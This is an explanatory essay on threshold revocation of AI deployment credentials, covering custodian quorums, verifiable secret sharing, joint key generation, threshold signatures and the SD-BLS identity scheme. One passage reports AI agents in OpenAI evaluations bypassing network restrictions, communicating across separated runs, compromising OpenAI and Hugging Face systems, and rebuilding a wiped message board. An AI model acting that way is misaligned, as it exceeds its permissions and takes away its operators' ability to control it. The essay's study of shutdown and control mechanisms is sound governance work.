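# Threshold revocation of AI deployment credentials: can a quorum of custodians stop a corrupted operator?

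## What a deployment credential could be, and who could be corrupted

Threshold revocation gives each of several custodians one share of the power to withdraw a permission, and an agreed number of them must act together to use it. Some digital identity schemes, such as SD-BLS, work this way so that one corrupted official cannot cancel a person's credential. Several writers on AI governance want a similar arrangement for the most capable AI models, in which a group of companies, evaluators and governments could jointly order a model to stop.

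The operator is the company, state body or person that runs the model on hardware it controls. The hard case is an operator that does not want to stop. Suppose the custodians agree that a model has become dangerous and publish a revocation with enough signatures to be valid, but the operator ignores it and keeps the model running. Whether the custodians' shared power to revoke can stop this operator depends on what exactly they revoked and on who or what refuses service afterwards.

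A similar situation already exists, though without custodians. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California recorded as undisputed that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it runs on the systems of the US Department of War. Anthropic also cannot see the department's prompts. Its usage policy forbids mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the court described that policy as a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. In April, Anthropic had told a federal appeals court that it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon had deployed, in a filing that Axios covered in *Anthropic* (2026). The California lawsuit concerned government retaliation against Anthropic, and the court did not consider the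 case of a department defying a justified order to stop. Still, if Anthropic came to think the deployment dangerous, it could invoke its contract but could not shut the model down itself.

### Issuer, holder, verifier

*Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2026), a guide for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, begins with the usual example of a credential, a driving licence. The licensing authority is the issuer, which makes and signs a set of statements about the driver, who is the holder. The verifier is whoever checks the licence before granting something, such as a clerk at a car-hire desk. In the digital version the issuer's signature is cryptographic, so the verifier can confirm who issued the credential and that nobody has altered it.

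Revocation is a published act that invalidates a credential before it expires. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) sets out the W3C's standard method. The issuer publishes a long string of bits, one for each credential, and changes a 0 to a 1 to mark a credential as revoked. The default list covers 131,072 credentials and takes up 16 kilobytes before compression. Revocation under this standard is irreversible, though a separate status, suspension, can be reversed. The standard also lets a party other than the issuer publish the list, for "technical, legal, institutional, political, and other reasons", so a group of custodians could hold that power.

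Another way to end a permission is to let it expire. Plasencia and Watanabe, in *An Analysis of Revocation Schemes for Verifiable Credentials*, describe credentials with very short lifetimes that the issuer has to keep reissuing. The issuer can end one by declining to renew it, without publishing a revocation. The equivalent for an AI model is a renewal licence, a short-lived permission that someone must keep re-signing for the model to keep running. The drawbacks are that someone must constantly reissue licences and that a refusal to renew takes effect only when the current licence expires.

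A driver whose licence has been revoked can still drive. The revocation matters only when a police officer or a hire clerk checks the list and refuses the driver. The enforcement point is the party or component that refuses service once permission is gone. For a driving licence, this is already someone other than the driver, but for an AI model, somebody has to arrange for the enforcement point to be outside the operator's control.

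### The parts of an AI deployment

The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the core of a deployment. They are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. The chips are specialised processors housed in a data centre, which supplies power, cooling and network connections. The operator controls the software on those machines and decides who may use the model. Customers send the model requests, either directly or through products that other companies have built on it. The developer that trained the weights may also be the operator, or may have handed the weights to someone else, as Anthropic does with the Department of War.

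A stop can act on any of these parts. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list measures for developers, from blocking individual users and capping the number of requests, through removing features and prohibiting certain uses, to pulling the model from the market, cutting power to the machines and destroying the model. All of these measures require that the party who wants the stop still controls access. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for models whose weights are public, and that a developer would probably have no control over stolen copies.

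The comparison with a driving licence is weakest when it comes to copying, because a licence names one person, who can be in only one place at a time. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that the same weights can run as many simultaneous instances, and that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without tying it to particular hardware. A credential issued to "the model" would therefore attach to a file that might be in many places, some of them unknown to the issuer.

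The operator is the natural holder of a deployment credential, but the verifier could be the chip, the hosting company or the customers. An operator that owns its chips and its building, and uses the model only internally, may be verifying its own credential.

### Four things the phrase can mean

No standard AI deployment credential exists. Otsuka and colleagues examined ten standards, specifications, regulations and guidelines relevant to the identity of AI agents (models that take actions with software tools) and found that none covers an agent's whole life. The only one they rated production-ready identifies running processes but does not handle authorisation. The closest thing a model has to an identity document is the model card, in which a developer describes its training data, intended use and test results. The card provides no cryptographic guarantee that the model running is the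 one it describes.

Proposals for agent credentials have the same problem as driving licences. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out a contractual "kill switch" with which a person or company can revoke an agent's authority to act for them. Revocation has no effect on an unauthorised copy of the agent, because the copy holds no credential. The only obstacle is that other parties who follow the scheme will refuse to deal with the copy.

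In existing proposals and practice, "deployment credential" could refer to four quite different objects.

One possible credential is a licence for the chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits into each AI chip, each of which halts part of the chip's work unless it has recently received a signed licence. Petrie chose renewal over revocation because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that someone has shielded, disconnected from the internet and put in an unknown place. To protect the signing keys from theft, Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use them. The advantage of this design is that the check stays with the chip wherever it goes, and an operator who owns the chip still does not control the check. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded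 twenty hardware mechanisms by readiness and placed off-switches of this kind among those that are plausible but lack working prototypes.

A decryption key for the weights is a different kind of credential. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training and the model stays unusable outside authorised environments until an oversight body grants a key. Several parties might have to release the key jointly. If the operator has kept an unencrypted copy of the weights, revoking the key has no effect, so this credential looks much better suited to controlling whether a deployment begins than to ending one. The paper presents locking as a tool "to delay or gate deployment" and not as a full safeguard against loss of control.

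The most familiar candidate is an account with a hosting company, which can suspend an operator that rents its chips. Providers already take similar steps against the customers who use a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that Anthropic has documented procedures for moving a customer from throttling to suspension to termination, and that Google's cloud terms include consent-and-revocation procedures for designated Claude models. Ansari rates access control by cloud providers as deployable today, but with a large gap. A suspended customer can move to a provider in a less regulated country, and cloud providers can't control machines on the operator's own premises.

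Finally, the credential could be a legal permission, which a public authority withdraws by order. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026. The bill would require large developers to keep the ability to shut a model down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

Withdrawing one of these leaves the others in place. An operator that loses its hosting account may still have decrypted weights and working chips. The threshold versions are mostly still proposals. Ansari found no prototype of a system in which several parties must cryptographically approve a large training run, and lists basic open questions, such as what happens when one signatory does not respond. As of April 2026, proposals for several jurisdictions to share the power to disable chips remotely were concepts without detailed designs.

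### Who a corrupted operator could be

In cryptography, a party counts as corrupted if it departs from the rules for any reason, even if nobody bribed it and it believes it is doing right. A stop depends on how much of the operator's organisation would still carry it out.

A corrupted engineer with administrator access might copy the weights or restart a server after the shutdown, but the engineer's colleagues and managers would still want to obey the custodians and could look for the breach. An outside intruder may have the same access and may copy the weights to machines that nobody can find. The model could then keep running even though the company has obeyed the custodians.

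An AI agent might also hold the access. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026. Agents in internal training and security evaluations bypassed network restrictions, communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new one within days of evaluations restarting. Engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. The agents undid a restriction that their operator had imposed, which is a milder version of the case where human managers accept the custodians' decision but cannot carry it out. It is milder because the agents were not defying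 a shutdown order and OpenAI did stop the incident.

A corrupted leadership is worse in one respect, because the people who refuse to stop the deployment also run the company's own controls. O'Brien and colleagues list possible motives for refusing, including lost revenue, damage to reputation when customers' products break, and fear that less cautious rivals will carry on. In this case and those that follow, a useful enforcement point has to lie outside the company.

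The corrupted operator could also be a state. In February 2026, according to the California court, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that his department had other suppliers, who would "never hold any veto power over" it, and warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without restrictions. A state that operates a model can own the data centre and direct the officials who would enforce a stop, and it also has laboratories. Petrie designed the chip licence mainly against a secret private project with something like a billion dollars, and treats a nation-state with physical access to the chips as the more ambitious threat.

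### Five custodians, any three of whom can act

Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and that no structure connects them. Independent evaluators can check and warn but cannot stop anything, and governments can regulate only within their borders. Their remedy starts with publishing the names of the people who can say no, and involves no cryptography. A group of custodians would be another way to connect these parties.

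Suppose there are five custodians: the developer that trained the model, the hosting company that rents the operator at least some of its machines, an independent evaluator, the regulator in the operator's home country, and a foreign regulator. Each holds one share of the power to stop the model, and any three can stop it by acting together. This is a 3-of-5 threshold. In general, a k-of-n threshold requires at least k of the n custodians to act, and any group of at least k is a quorum. The operator holds no share unless it is also the developer or the host, in which case one of the five custodians is corrupted from the start.

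Such a group can fail in two ways. Corrupted custodians can force a shutdown without good cause (a wrongful stop), or corrupted or absent custodians can prevent a justified one (a blocked stop). In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda for a global "Off Switch", Barnett and Scher (2025) leave open who should hold the switch and how to balance false alarms against missed stops. They also ask how to secure the switch against illegitimate power grabs, human hackers and a misaligned AI that uses it to shut off other AI systems.

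Governments will worry about wrongful stops at least as much as about stops that are blocked. In a March 2026 memorandum, the Department of War warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" its model during military operations. The court found nothing in the record to explain how Anthropic could do so, and ruled that the measures against the company were unlawful retaliation. The department's objection would be stronger against a revocation system that could actually disable a model.

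With a three-of-five quorum, it takes three corrupted custodians to cause a wrongful stop and three corrupted or absent ones to block a justified one. If a government runs the model itself, and the developer and hosting company are both based in its country, it can pressure both companies and instruct its own regulator. That would give it three of the five shares without stealing a key.

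## Dividing a key among custodians so that anyone can check the shares

A chip or a hosting company must be able to tell the custodians' signature from a forgery, whether the custodians publish a revocation or decline to sign the next renewal licence. Their power therefore depends on a private signing key, which is a very large number. If each of the five custodians held a copy of this stop key, any one of them could act alone. A single theft or fire could defeat the arrangement if only one custodian held it. Secret sharing divides the key so that a quorum can rebuild it and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

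### Shamir's scheme

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, started from a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's solution uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine one polynomial of degree k − 1 or less. For a threshold of three, the dealer (who creates the secret and distributes the shares) picks a random polynomial of degree two whose value at zero is the secret. Each custodian receives the polynomial's value at a different nonzero point.

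Suppose the secret is 7 and the dealer picks the random coefficients 3 and 2, which gives the polynomial 7 + 3x + 2x². All arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. The developer receives the value at x = 1, which is 12, and the hosting company receives the value at x = 2, which is 21. The evaluator receives the value at x = 3, where the polynomial equals 34, which reduces to 11. The home regulator receives 5, the value at x = 4, and the foreign regulator receives 3, the value at x = 5.

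To rebuild the secret, the developer, the host and the evaluator multiply their shares by 3, −3 and 1 and add the results: 36 − 63 + 11 = −16, which is 7 modulo 23. These multipliers depend only on who takes part. Each custodian's multiplier is a product of fractions, one for each partner. The numerator is the partner's position, and the denominator is the partner's position minus the custodian's own. For the developer, at position 1, the multiplier is 2/(2 − 1) × 3/(3 − 1) = 3. A different trio uses different multipliers but also gets 7.

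If the developer and the host try this without a third custodian, they can work out only that the secret equals the missing share minus 4. The missing share could be any number from 0 to 22, so the secret could be too. Exactly one polynomial fits the two known shares for each possible secret. For example, the polynomial would be 2x + 10x² if the secret were 0, and 8 + 13x + 14x² if it were 8. The dealer was equally likely to have picked any of these 23 polynomials, so no amount of computing power would help the pair find the secret.

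Shamir recommended setting n = 2k − 1, so that, for example, any three of five shares can recover the key. The key then survives the loss of two shares and stays secret even if two of the remaining three leak.

### A dealer who hands out useless shares

All of this assumes an honest dealer. Suppose the dealer gives the evaluator 12 instead of 11. The evaluator can't tell, because both numbers look equally random. The developer, the host and the evaluator would rebuild 8, while the developer, the host and the home regulator would still rebuild 7. Feldman (1987), in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, pointed out that honest participants might never learn that different groups would recover different secrets. Having the dealer sign each share doesn't help, because a signature proves where the share came from, not that it is correct. A dealer who wanted every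 quorum to fail could hand out five random numbers.

The dealer of a stop key might well be the developer or the operator, which has the most to lose from a stop. If the dealer sabotages the key by handing out invalid shares, how soon anyone finds out depends on how often the custodians use it. If the key signs renewal licences, the fault shows at the first renewal, when the model stops or never starts. If it signs revocations, the fault could stay hidden until an emergency, perhaps for years. Five honest custodians could then all agree to stop a model and find that they can't produce a valid signature. The shares of a key that is meant to sit unused therefore need to be checked on the day it is created.

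### Feldman's commitments

Feldman's check relies on raising a fixed number to a secret power modulo a prime. This is easy to do, but recovering the power from the result, known as the discrete logarithm problem, is something nobody can do on present computers when the numbers are large and properly chosen.

In this example, the fixed number is 2 and the prime is 47. Powers of 2 modulo 47 repeat every 23 steps, so the exponents follow the same modulo-23 arithmetic as the shares. The dealer publishes a commitment to each coefficient of the polynomial: 2⁷ = 34 for the secret, 2³ = 8 and 2² = 4. The developer, whose share is 12, multiplies the commitments together and gets 1,088, which is 7 modulo 47. The developer then computes 2¹² = 4,096, which is also 7 modulo 47, so the share is good.

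The check works because multiplying powers adds their exponents. The developer has therefore evaluated the polynomial at x = 1 without seeing its coefficients. Custodians at other positions first raise the commitments to powers determined by their position. The evaluator, at position 3, computes 34 × 8³ × 4⁹, which is 27. The correct share of 11 passes because 2¹¹ is also 27, while the false share of 12 fails because 2¹² is 7.

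The commitment to the secret, 34, is public. With numbers this small, anyone could try all 23 powers and find the secret, 7. That is infeasible at realistic sizes, but the commitment still reveals some information about the secret, which cryptographers often count as a flaw in Feldman's scheme. Chen and Lindell, in *Feldman’s Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority*, argue that this does no harm when the secret is a signing key, because the commitment is then just the matching public key. For a stop key it is even useful, because anyone can check that the custodians hold shares of the right key by comparing the commitment with the public key that the chips or the hosting company accept.

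With Feldman's check, though, only the recipient of a share can test it, because each share is sent privately. If the evaluator announces that its share is bad, outsiders cannot tell whether the dealer or the evaluator is lying. Das, Xiang and colleagues describe the usual remedy in *Verifiable Secret Sharing Simplified*: a round of complaints in which the dealer must publish the share of anyone who complains. An honest dealer then exposes only the shares of dishonest complainers. However, every custodian has to be present to check and complain, and the public has to assume that those who don't complain have valid shares.

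### Schoenmakers' publicly verifiable scheme

In publicly verifiable secret sharing (PVSS), the dealer encrypts all the shares and publishes them with a proof that they are correct. *A Simple Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing Scheme* (Schoenmakers, 1999) gives a version that needs only the kind of arithmetic Feldman used. The same small numbers are enough to work through it.

To set up the scheme, the participants agree on a second fixed number, say 6, chosen so that nobody knows which power of 2 it is. Each custodian picks a private key and registers 6 raised to that power, modulo 47, as its public key. If the developer's private key is 4, its public key is 27, because 6⁴ is 27 modulo 47.

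**Distributing the shares.** The dealer publishes the commitments 34, 8 and 4, as before. To encrypt the developer's share, the dealer raises the developer's public key to the power of the share, giving 27¹² = 36, and publishes the result. The dealer does the same for the other four custodians and sends nothing in private.

**Proving that the shares are right.** Anyone can compute from the commitments, as the developer did earlier, that 2 raised to the developer's correct share is 7. The dealer must now show that the power that turns 2 into 7 also turns 27 into 36, without revealing that this power is 12. Schoenmakers uses a protocol by Chaum and Pedersen for this:

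1. The dealer picks a random number, say 5, and publishes 2⁵ = 32 and 27⁵ = 42.
2. The dealer receives a random challenge, say 3.
3. The dealer answers with 5 − 12 × 3 = −31, which is 15 modulo 23.
4. The verifier checks that 2¹⁵ × 7³ is 32 and that 27¹⁵ × 36³ is 42. Both are true.

The random 5 hides the 12 inside the answer. If the two powers were different, the dealer could answer at most one of the possible challenges correctly, so with numbers of realistic size a cheating dealer has almost no chance of passing. The dealer computes the challenge as a cryptographic hash of the published values, so no live verifier is needed and the dealer cannot control the challenge. The proof is then a fixed piece of data that anyone can check at any time. For a three-of-five scheme, the dealer publishes only eight group elements (the three commitments and five encrypted shares), one challenge and five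 answers.

When the custodians want to recover the secret, the developer decrypts its share with its private key, 4. Since 4 × 6 is 1 modulo 23, it raises 36 to the power 6 and gets 37, which is 6¹². It publishes 37 with a second proof of the same type, showing that the power that turns 6 into 27 also turns 37 into 36. Anyone can therefore discard a false share before it corrupts the result.

**Pooling.** The host and the evaluator publish 17 and 14 in the same way. The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 now serve as exponents, and 37³ × 17⁻³ × 14 comes to 4, which is 6⁷. The custodians have recovered 6⁷, not 7 itself. Nobody has revealed a private key, so they can use the same keys for the next secret.

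If a proof fails during distribution, everyone can see that the dealer has failed, and the protocol stops. No complaint round is needed because, in Schoenmakers' words, "there is no need for the individual participants to check their own shares".

One practical drawback is that the recovered secret is an element of the group, like 6⁷, and not an ordinary number like 7. Das and colleagues note that standard threshold systems cannot use it because their keys are ordinary numbers. A secret of this type could still unlock an encrypted file, such as a model's weights. For a signing key, Chen and Lindell combine Feldman's commitments with a form of encryption whose contents anyone can check. Das and colleagues consider such encryption resource-intensive and instead have each custodian test its own share and sign an acknowledgement. The dealer then publishes the acknowledgements and the shares of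 any custodians that did not answer. With five custodians, this method tolerates two corrupted ones if messages arrive within a known time, and one if messages can take arbitrarily long.

### What an outsider can and cannot verify

A journalist or a foreign government can use the published data to verify that each encrypted share contains the right value for the public key it names, and that all five values lie on one polynomial. There are three commitments, so the polynomial has degree at most two, and any three custodians who decrypt their shares correctly will recover the same secret. An outsider can also see if the dealer has secretly lowered the threshold by setting the highest coefficient to zero, because the commitment to that coefficient would be 1. During recovery, the outsider can check each decrypted share as well.

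Checking the shares does not establish what the secret opens. Anyone can compare the public key with Feldman's commitments, but Schoenmakers' proofs do not connect the recovered secret to any particular file of weights. A dealer could share one secret correctly and encrypt the weights with another.

The proofs also don't establish who the custodians are. One ministry could generate three of the five key pairs and register them under three names, and every proof would pass. Shamir described an open version of this arrangement, in which a company's president holds three shares and can sign alone, but a proof about shares cannot reveal that one party secretly holds several. It also cannot show that a custodian still has its private key, and real groups of key holders have lost theirs. No cryptographic proof can show whether a custodian will act when the others ask.

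The most serious gap for stopping a corrupted operator is that the dealer knew the whole secret before dividing it and cannot prove that it kept no copy. If the operator dealt the shares of a key that signs renewal licences and kept a copy of the key, it could sign its own licences indefinitely, whatever the custodians decided.

### Creating a key without a dealer

The custodians can avoid this problem by creating the key jointly, so that no party holds all of it. *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024), a disclosure by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains the standard method, which is due to Pedersen. Each custodian picks a random secret and uses Feldman's scheme to give every other custodian a share of it. Each custodian then adds up the shares it has received. The sum of several polynomials is another polynomial, so these totals are shares of the sum of all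 the secrets, which is the joint key. If the five custodians pick 4, 9, 1, 20 and 19, the joint key is 53, or 7 modulo 23. As long as one custodian picks its number at random and keeps it secret, the other four cannot work out the key from their own numbers. Any three custodians can still rebuild the key by pooling their shares.

With five dealers, any one of them can cheat. Trail of Bits found that ten implementations let a single participant secretly raise the threshold. In a three-of-five group, the cheat would use a polynomial of degree five where the others use degree two. The sum then has degree five, so rebuilding the key takes six shares, and only five exist. The key looks normal until someone tries to use it, and some systems might then wrongly identify honest participants as the cause of the failure. To prevent the attack, the software only has to count the commitments each participant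 publishes and reject any list of the wrong length. One company, Chainflip, was already doing this. The protocol was sound, but the programmers had left out a one-line check, so custodians of a stop key would need audits of both the protocol and the software.

Participants may also disagree about whether the procedure worked. A draft specification by Blockstream Research gives the example of a two-of-three Bitcoin wallet in which a malicious participant sends one partner a bad share and the other a good one. The partner with the good share believes the wallet is ready and may pay money into it, but can never move that money without the malicious participant's help. Custodians of a stop key would likewise have to confirm to one another that they had all finished before anyone relied on the key.

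A subtler weakness of Pedersen's method is that a participant can influence the final key by waiting to see the others' public values before choosing its own. Chen and Lindell prevent this by making everyone commit to their contribution before anyone reveals theirs. The influence does not always matter. Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk (2007) proved in *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* that Pedersen's simpler method is good enough for Schnorr signatures, which are widely used.

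Joint generation is also harder to organise. According to *Federated Distributed Key Generation* (2025), the classical protocols effectively require everyone to take part on time, or else the group must abort or start again. The paper's alternative lets each participant name a personal set of guardians, who can later supply that participant's part of the key if enough of them act. In the 2020 talk *Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing and Its Use in Threshold Cryptography*, Schoenmakers said a major advantage of PVSS is that a dealer can choose new custodians for each secret and skip joint generation. That is convenient where people trust the dealer to forget the secret, but they can't trust an operator that might resist a stop to do so.

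### When most of the custodians may be corrupted

Chen and Lindell's version of Feldman's scheme is secure for any threshold k, provided that fewer than k participants are corrupted, whereas much of the older work on verifiable sharing assumes that most participants are honest. In a four-of-five group using their version, the shares of two participants would still be safe and consistent if the other three were corrupted.

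The dealer sends out the commitments and shares as in Feldman's scheme and also proves that it knows the polynomial behind the commitments. Every custodian then sends the commitments it received to all the others. A custodian aborts if its share fails the test or if it sees two copies of the commitments that differ. The exchange takes two rounds. In a variant for when some custodians are offline, those online check the encrypted shares of those offline. If at least one honest custodian finishes without aborting, every honest offline custodian is certain to have a valid share waiting.

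The drawback is that any corrupted participant can make the procedure fail. Chen and Lindell call this security with abort and state that public verifiability does not guarantee the honest parties a result. Completion can be guaranteed under stronger assumptions. *Adaptively Secure, Universally Composable Distributed Generation of Discrete-Logarithm Based Keys* achieves this in three rounds if a majority is honest.

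How much an abort matters depends on whether the operator may run the model before the custodians finish setting up their key. If so, an operator with one colluding custodian can stall the setup indefinitely without losing anything. If the model cannot start until the custodians have a working key, stalling also delays the operator's own deployment. Something other than the cryptography would have to enforce the requirement that the key comes first.

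### Signing without rebuilding the key

Shamir imagined a company whose cheques need approval from three executives. Each inserts a card holding one share of the signing key into a machine, which rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Whoever controls the machine could copy the key before it is destroyed. With a threshold signature, the custodians sign jointly without ever rebuilding the key.

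This works well for Schnorr signatures, because the signer only multiplies the key by a number and adds another. Suppose one person held the key 7. The signer would pick a random number, say 17, and publish 2¹⁷ = 36 modulo 47. A hash of this value and the message would give a challenge, say 2, and the signer would answer with 17 + 2 × 7 = 31, which is 8 modulo 23. Anyone who knows the public key, 34, can check that 2⁸ and 36 × 34² are both 21 modulo 47.

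The developer, the host and the evaluator can produce the same signature together. They pick the random numbers 5, 8 and 4, which add up to 17. Each multiplies its share by its Shamir multiplier and by the challenge, then adds its random number. The developer gets 5 + 2 × 36, which is 8 modulo 23. The host gets 20 and the evaluator gets 3. These add up to 31, which is 8 modulo 23 and matches the answer in the earlier signature. Nobody has had to compute the key, 7.

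*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a protocol that follows this pattern and also protects against signers who choose their random numbers to exploit those of the other signers.

A chip or hosting company that receives the result can treat it as one ordinary signature. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) requires this interchangeability of the schemes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is collecting, along with a proof of security against participants who actively cheat. The call is meant to compile reference material and is not yet a standard. NIST was still hearing preview talks in September and October 2026, with 24 in that round.

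Threshold signatures also let the custodians rehearse a stop by signing a harmless test message, which doesn't expose the key. In a three-of-five group, three tests are enough to check every share if the developer and the host sign once with each of the other three custodians. A group that did this every few months would discover a sabotaged or lost share well before an emergency.

### Replacing the shares

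A stop key may have to last for years, which gives a thief time to steal one share after another. Shamir proposed changing the shares regularly while keeping the secret the same. To do this, the custodians add a new random polynomial whose value at zero is zero. Adding 6x + x², for example, changes the five shares from 12, 21, 11, 5 and 3 to 19, 14, 15, 22 and 12. The developer, the host and the evaluator now compute 57 − 42 + 15 = 30, which is still 7 modulo 23. A thief who stole the developer's and the host's shares before the change and the evaluator's after it would compute 11 instead of 7.

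In Chen and Lindell's protocol, each custodian in a quorum contributes a sharing of zero, and every custodian adds the contributions to its old share, so no single party picks the new polynomial. To remove a custodian, the others refresh their shares without giving it a new one. To add a custodian, each member of a quorum calculates part of the newcomer's share. The members first split these parts among themselves, because a newcomer who received them directly could work out the entire secret.

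Refreshing protects the key only if the custodians delete their old shares, because any three old shares can still rebuild it. Refreshing also lets a quorum exclude other custodians. If three of the five refreshed without the other two and deleted their own old shares, a stop would need all three of them, so any one could block it.

Refreshing the shares also does not help against an attacker who can calculate the secret from the public key. In *Proof in a Bottle*, Jakobsson and Finlow-Bates (2026) point out that a large enough quantum computer could calculate the secret from Feldman's commitments. Pedersen's commitments would keep the secret hidden, but the same attacker could forge shares that pass the check, so that different quorums rebuild different secrets. They propose recording a hash of every share on a public ledger before such computers exist, which would expose later forgeries.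 That does not protect a signing key whose public half is already known, because the attacker can calculate the key from the public half without any shares. The custodians would have to move to a quantum-resistant key, and Brandão and Peralta's call includes threshold versions of one type, ML-DSA. Every chip and hosting company that checks the custodians' signatures would then have to accept the new public key and reject the old one, and a chip with the old key fixed in its circuits could do neither.

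## How a quorum revokes a digital identity credential in SD-BLS

SD-BLS is a scheme for digital identity credentials. Each credential has its own secret number, called its revocation key, and the custodians hold shares of that number. To revoke the credential, a quorum of custodians rebuilds the number and publishes it. Custodians could instead sign every revocation with one shared key, but SD-BLS needs no signature because any verifier can check that the published number belongs to the credential, and an outsider has practically no chance of guessing it.

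In *SD-BLS*, Roio, Selvaggini and colleagues (2024) aim to protect people from abuse by the issuer of their credentials, such as a corrupted issuer revoking the credentials of journalists or activists. On an ordinary status list, one official can do this by changing a single bit from 0 to 1. According to the project's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Privacy Preserving Selective Disclosure and Issuer Revocation of Verifiable Credentials* (2024), the identity systems under development in Europe and the United States lack basic protection against this kind of abuse.

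SD-BLS is designed mainly to prevent wrongful revocations, where the issuer is the suspected wrongdoer and the holder is the likely victim. Its defences against a dishonest holder are much weaker, but the holder is the suspect when an AI model's operator refuses to stop.

### One signature made with two keys

SD-BLS uses BLS signatures, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, which work with points on an elliptic curve. Adding seven copies of a point G gives 7·G. This serves the same purpose as 2⁷ in Feldman's commitments, because when the multiplier is large, nobody can recover it from the result.

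Roio and colleagues chose a curve with two groups of points and a function called a pairing, written e, that takes one point from each group. If H is in the first group and G2 is in the second, then e(7·H, G2) = e(H, 7·G2). The pairing lets anyone check, without learning the number, that H and G2 were multiplied by the same number.

The issuer has a private key, sk, and publishes pk = sk·G2, where G2 is a fixed point that everyone knows. To make an ordinary BLS signature on a statement such as "above18=true", it would hash the statement to a point H and compute sk·H. An SD-BLS credential also has a random revocation key, rev, with a public part:

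r = rev·G2

The credential's signature, σ, is the sum of two BLS signatures on the same statement, one made with each key:

σ = sk·H + rev·H

The holder keeps the statement, σ and r. When the holder presents them, the verifier adds the two public keys and checks that:

e(σ, G2) = e(H, pk + r)

For example, suppose sk is 10 and rev is 7, with all arithmetic modulo 23. The signature is then 17·H, and the sum of the public keys is 17·G2. Both sides of the check contain the factor 17 once, so they are equal.

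The second signature is meant to force the holder to show r. If the issuer had signed with sk alone, the signature would verify against pk alone, and the holder of a revoked credential could leave r out. The combined signature fails verification without r, which the verifier compares with the list of revocations.

Holders can prove selected statements and keep the rest private. However, someone who has H and r can quickly guess a short statement such as "above18=true" by trying likely statements until one fits. Roio and colleagues recommend that the issuer add a random string to each statement before signing it.

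### From shares to a published number

SD-BLS has three administrative roles. The credential issuer signs the credential. A revocation dealer uses publicly verifiable secret sharing to divide rev into shares and distributes them to the custodians, who are called revocation issuers. The number of revocation issuers and the size of the quorum are configurable.

Suppose an interior ministry issues identity papers, and the five revocation issuers are the ministry, a court, an ombudsman, a data-protection authority and a bar association. Any three of them can revoke. If rev is 7, they can hold the same shares as the custodians of the stop key: 12, 21, 11, 5 and 3. To revoke a journalist's papers, the ministry must persuade two of the others. If the court and the ombudsman agree, the three use their shares to reconstruct rev, 7, and publish it on the revocation list.

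A verifier who later sees the journalist's credential goes through the list and tests whether

r = G2·rev

for any of the published numbers. When it reaches 7, the two sides match and it refuses the credential. A false entry does no harm to anyone's papers, because a number made up at random will not match any r.

Publication is permanent, because anyone who copied the 7 before the custodians deleted it from their list could publish it again, and it would still match. SD-BLS therefore has no equivalent of the suspension status in the World Wide Web Consortium's bit list. If the custodians revoke the journalist's papers for a month during an investigation and then clear the journalist, the issuer has to make a new credential with a new revocation key, and the dealer has to divide that key. A corrupted issuer could refuse, which would leave the journalist without papers just as revocation does,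 but the threshold does not cover this refusal.

The project's README speaks of a threshold for issuance as well as revocation, but the abstract of the paper describes one only for revocation.

Privacy makes the custodians' decision harder. A published revocation key is a random number that does not name anybody, and Roio and colleagues say the dealer has no access to private information. A court that saw only r and an encrypted share could not tell a journalist from a fraudster. Somebody has to tell the custodians whose credential it is and why it should be revoked. The issuer is best placed to do this, but is also the party the scheme is designed not to trust. An honest quorum could still revoke a journalist's credential because it was given false information. This would be less of a problem for an AI deployment, because the custodians would normally know which company they were stopping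 and could look for evidence from other sources.

The list also leaks later revocations to past verifiers. A bank that recorded r when the journalist opened an account can compare r with each new entry and learn of the revocation, even if the journalist never returns.

### Speed

Each revocation takes up 32 bytes, so an SD-BLS list is smaller than the standard 16-kilobyte bit list until it has 512 entries. With a million revocations, it would be 32 megabytes.

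The third version of the paper, from July 2024, used a hash map, a table in which lookup time stays about the same as entries are added. This was meant to keep checks very fast even on long lists. The fourth version, from August, describes a check whose time grows in proportion to the list. A verifier that follows it literally multiplies G2 by each published number in turn, so checking one credential against a list of a million entries could take a million multiplications. The formula also allows a verifier to multiply each new entry by G2 once, when downloading it, and store the results in a table. The verifier could then look up each r directly, and checks would again take roughly constant time.

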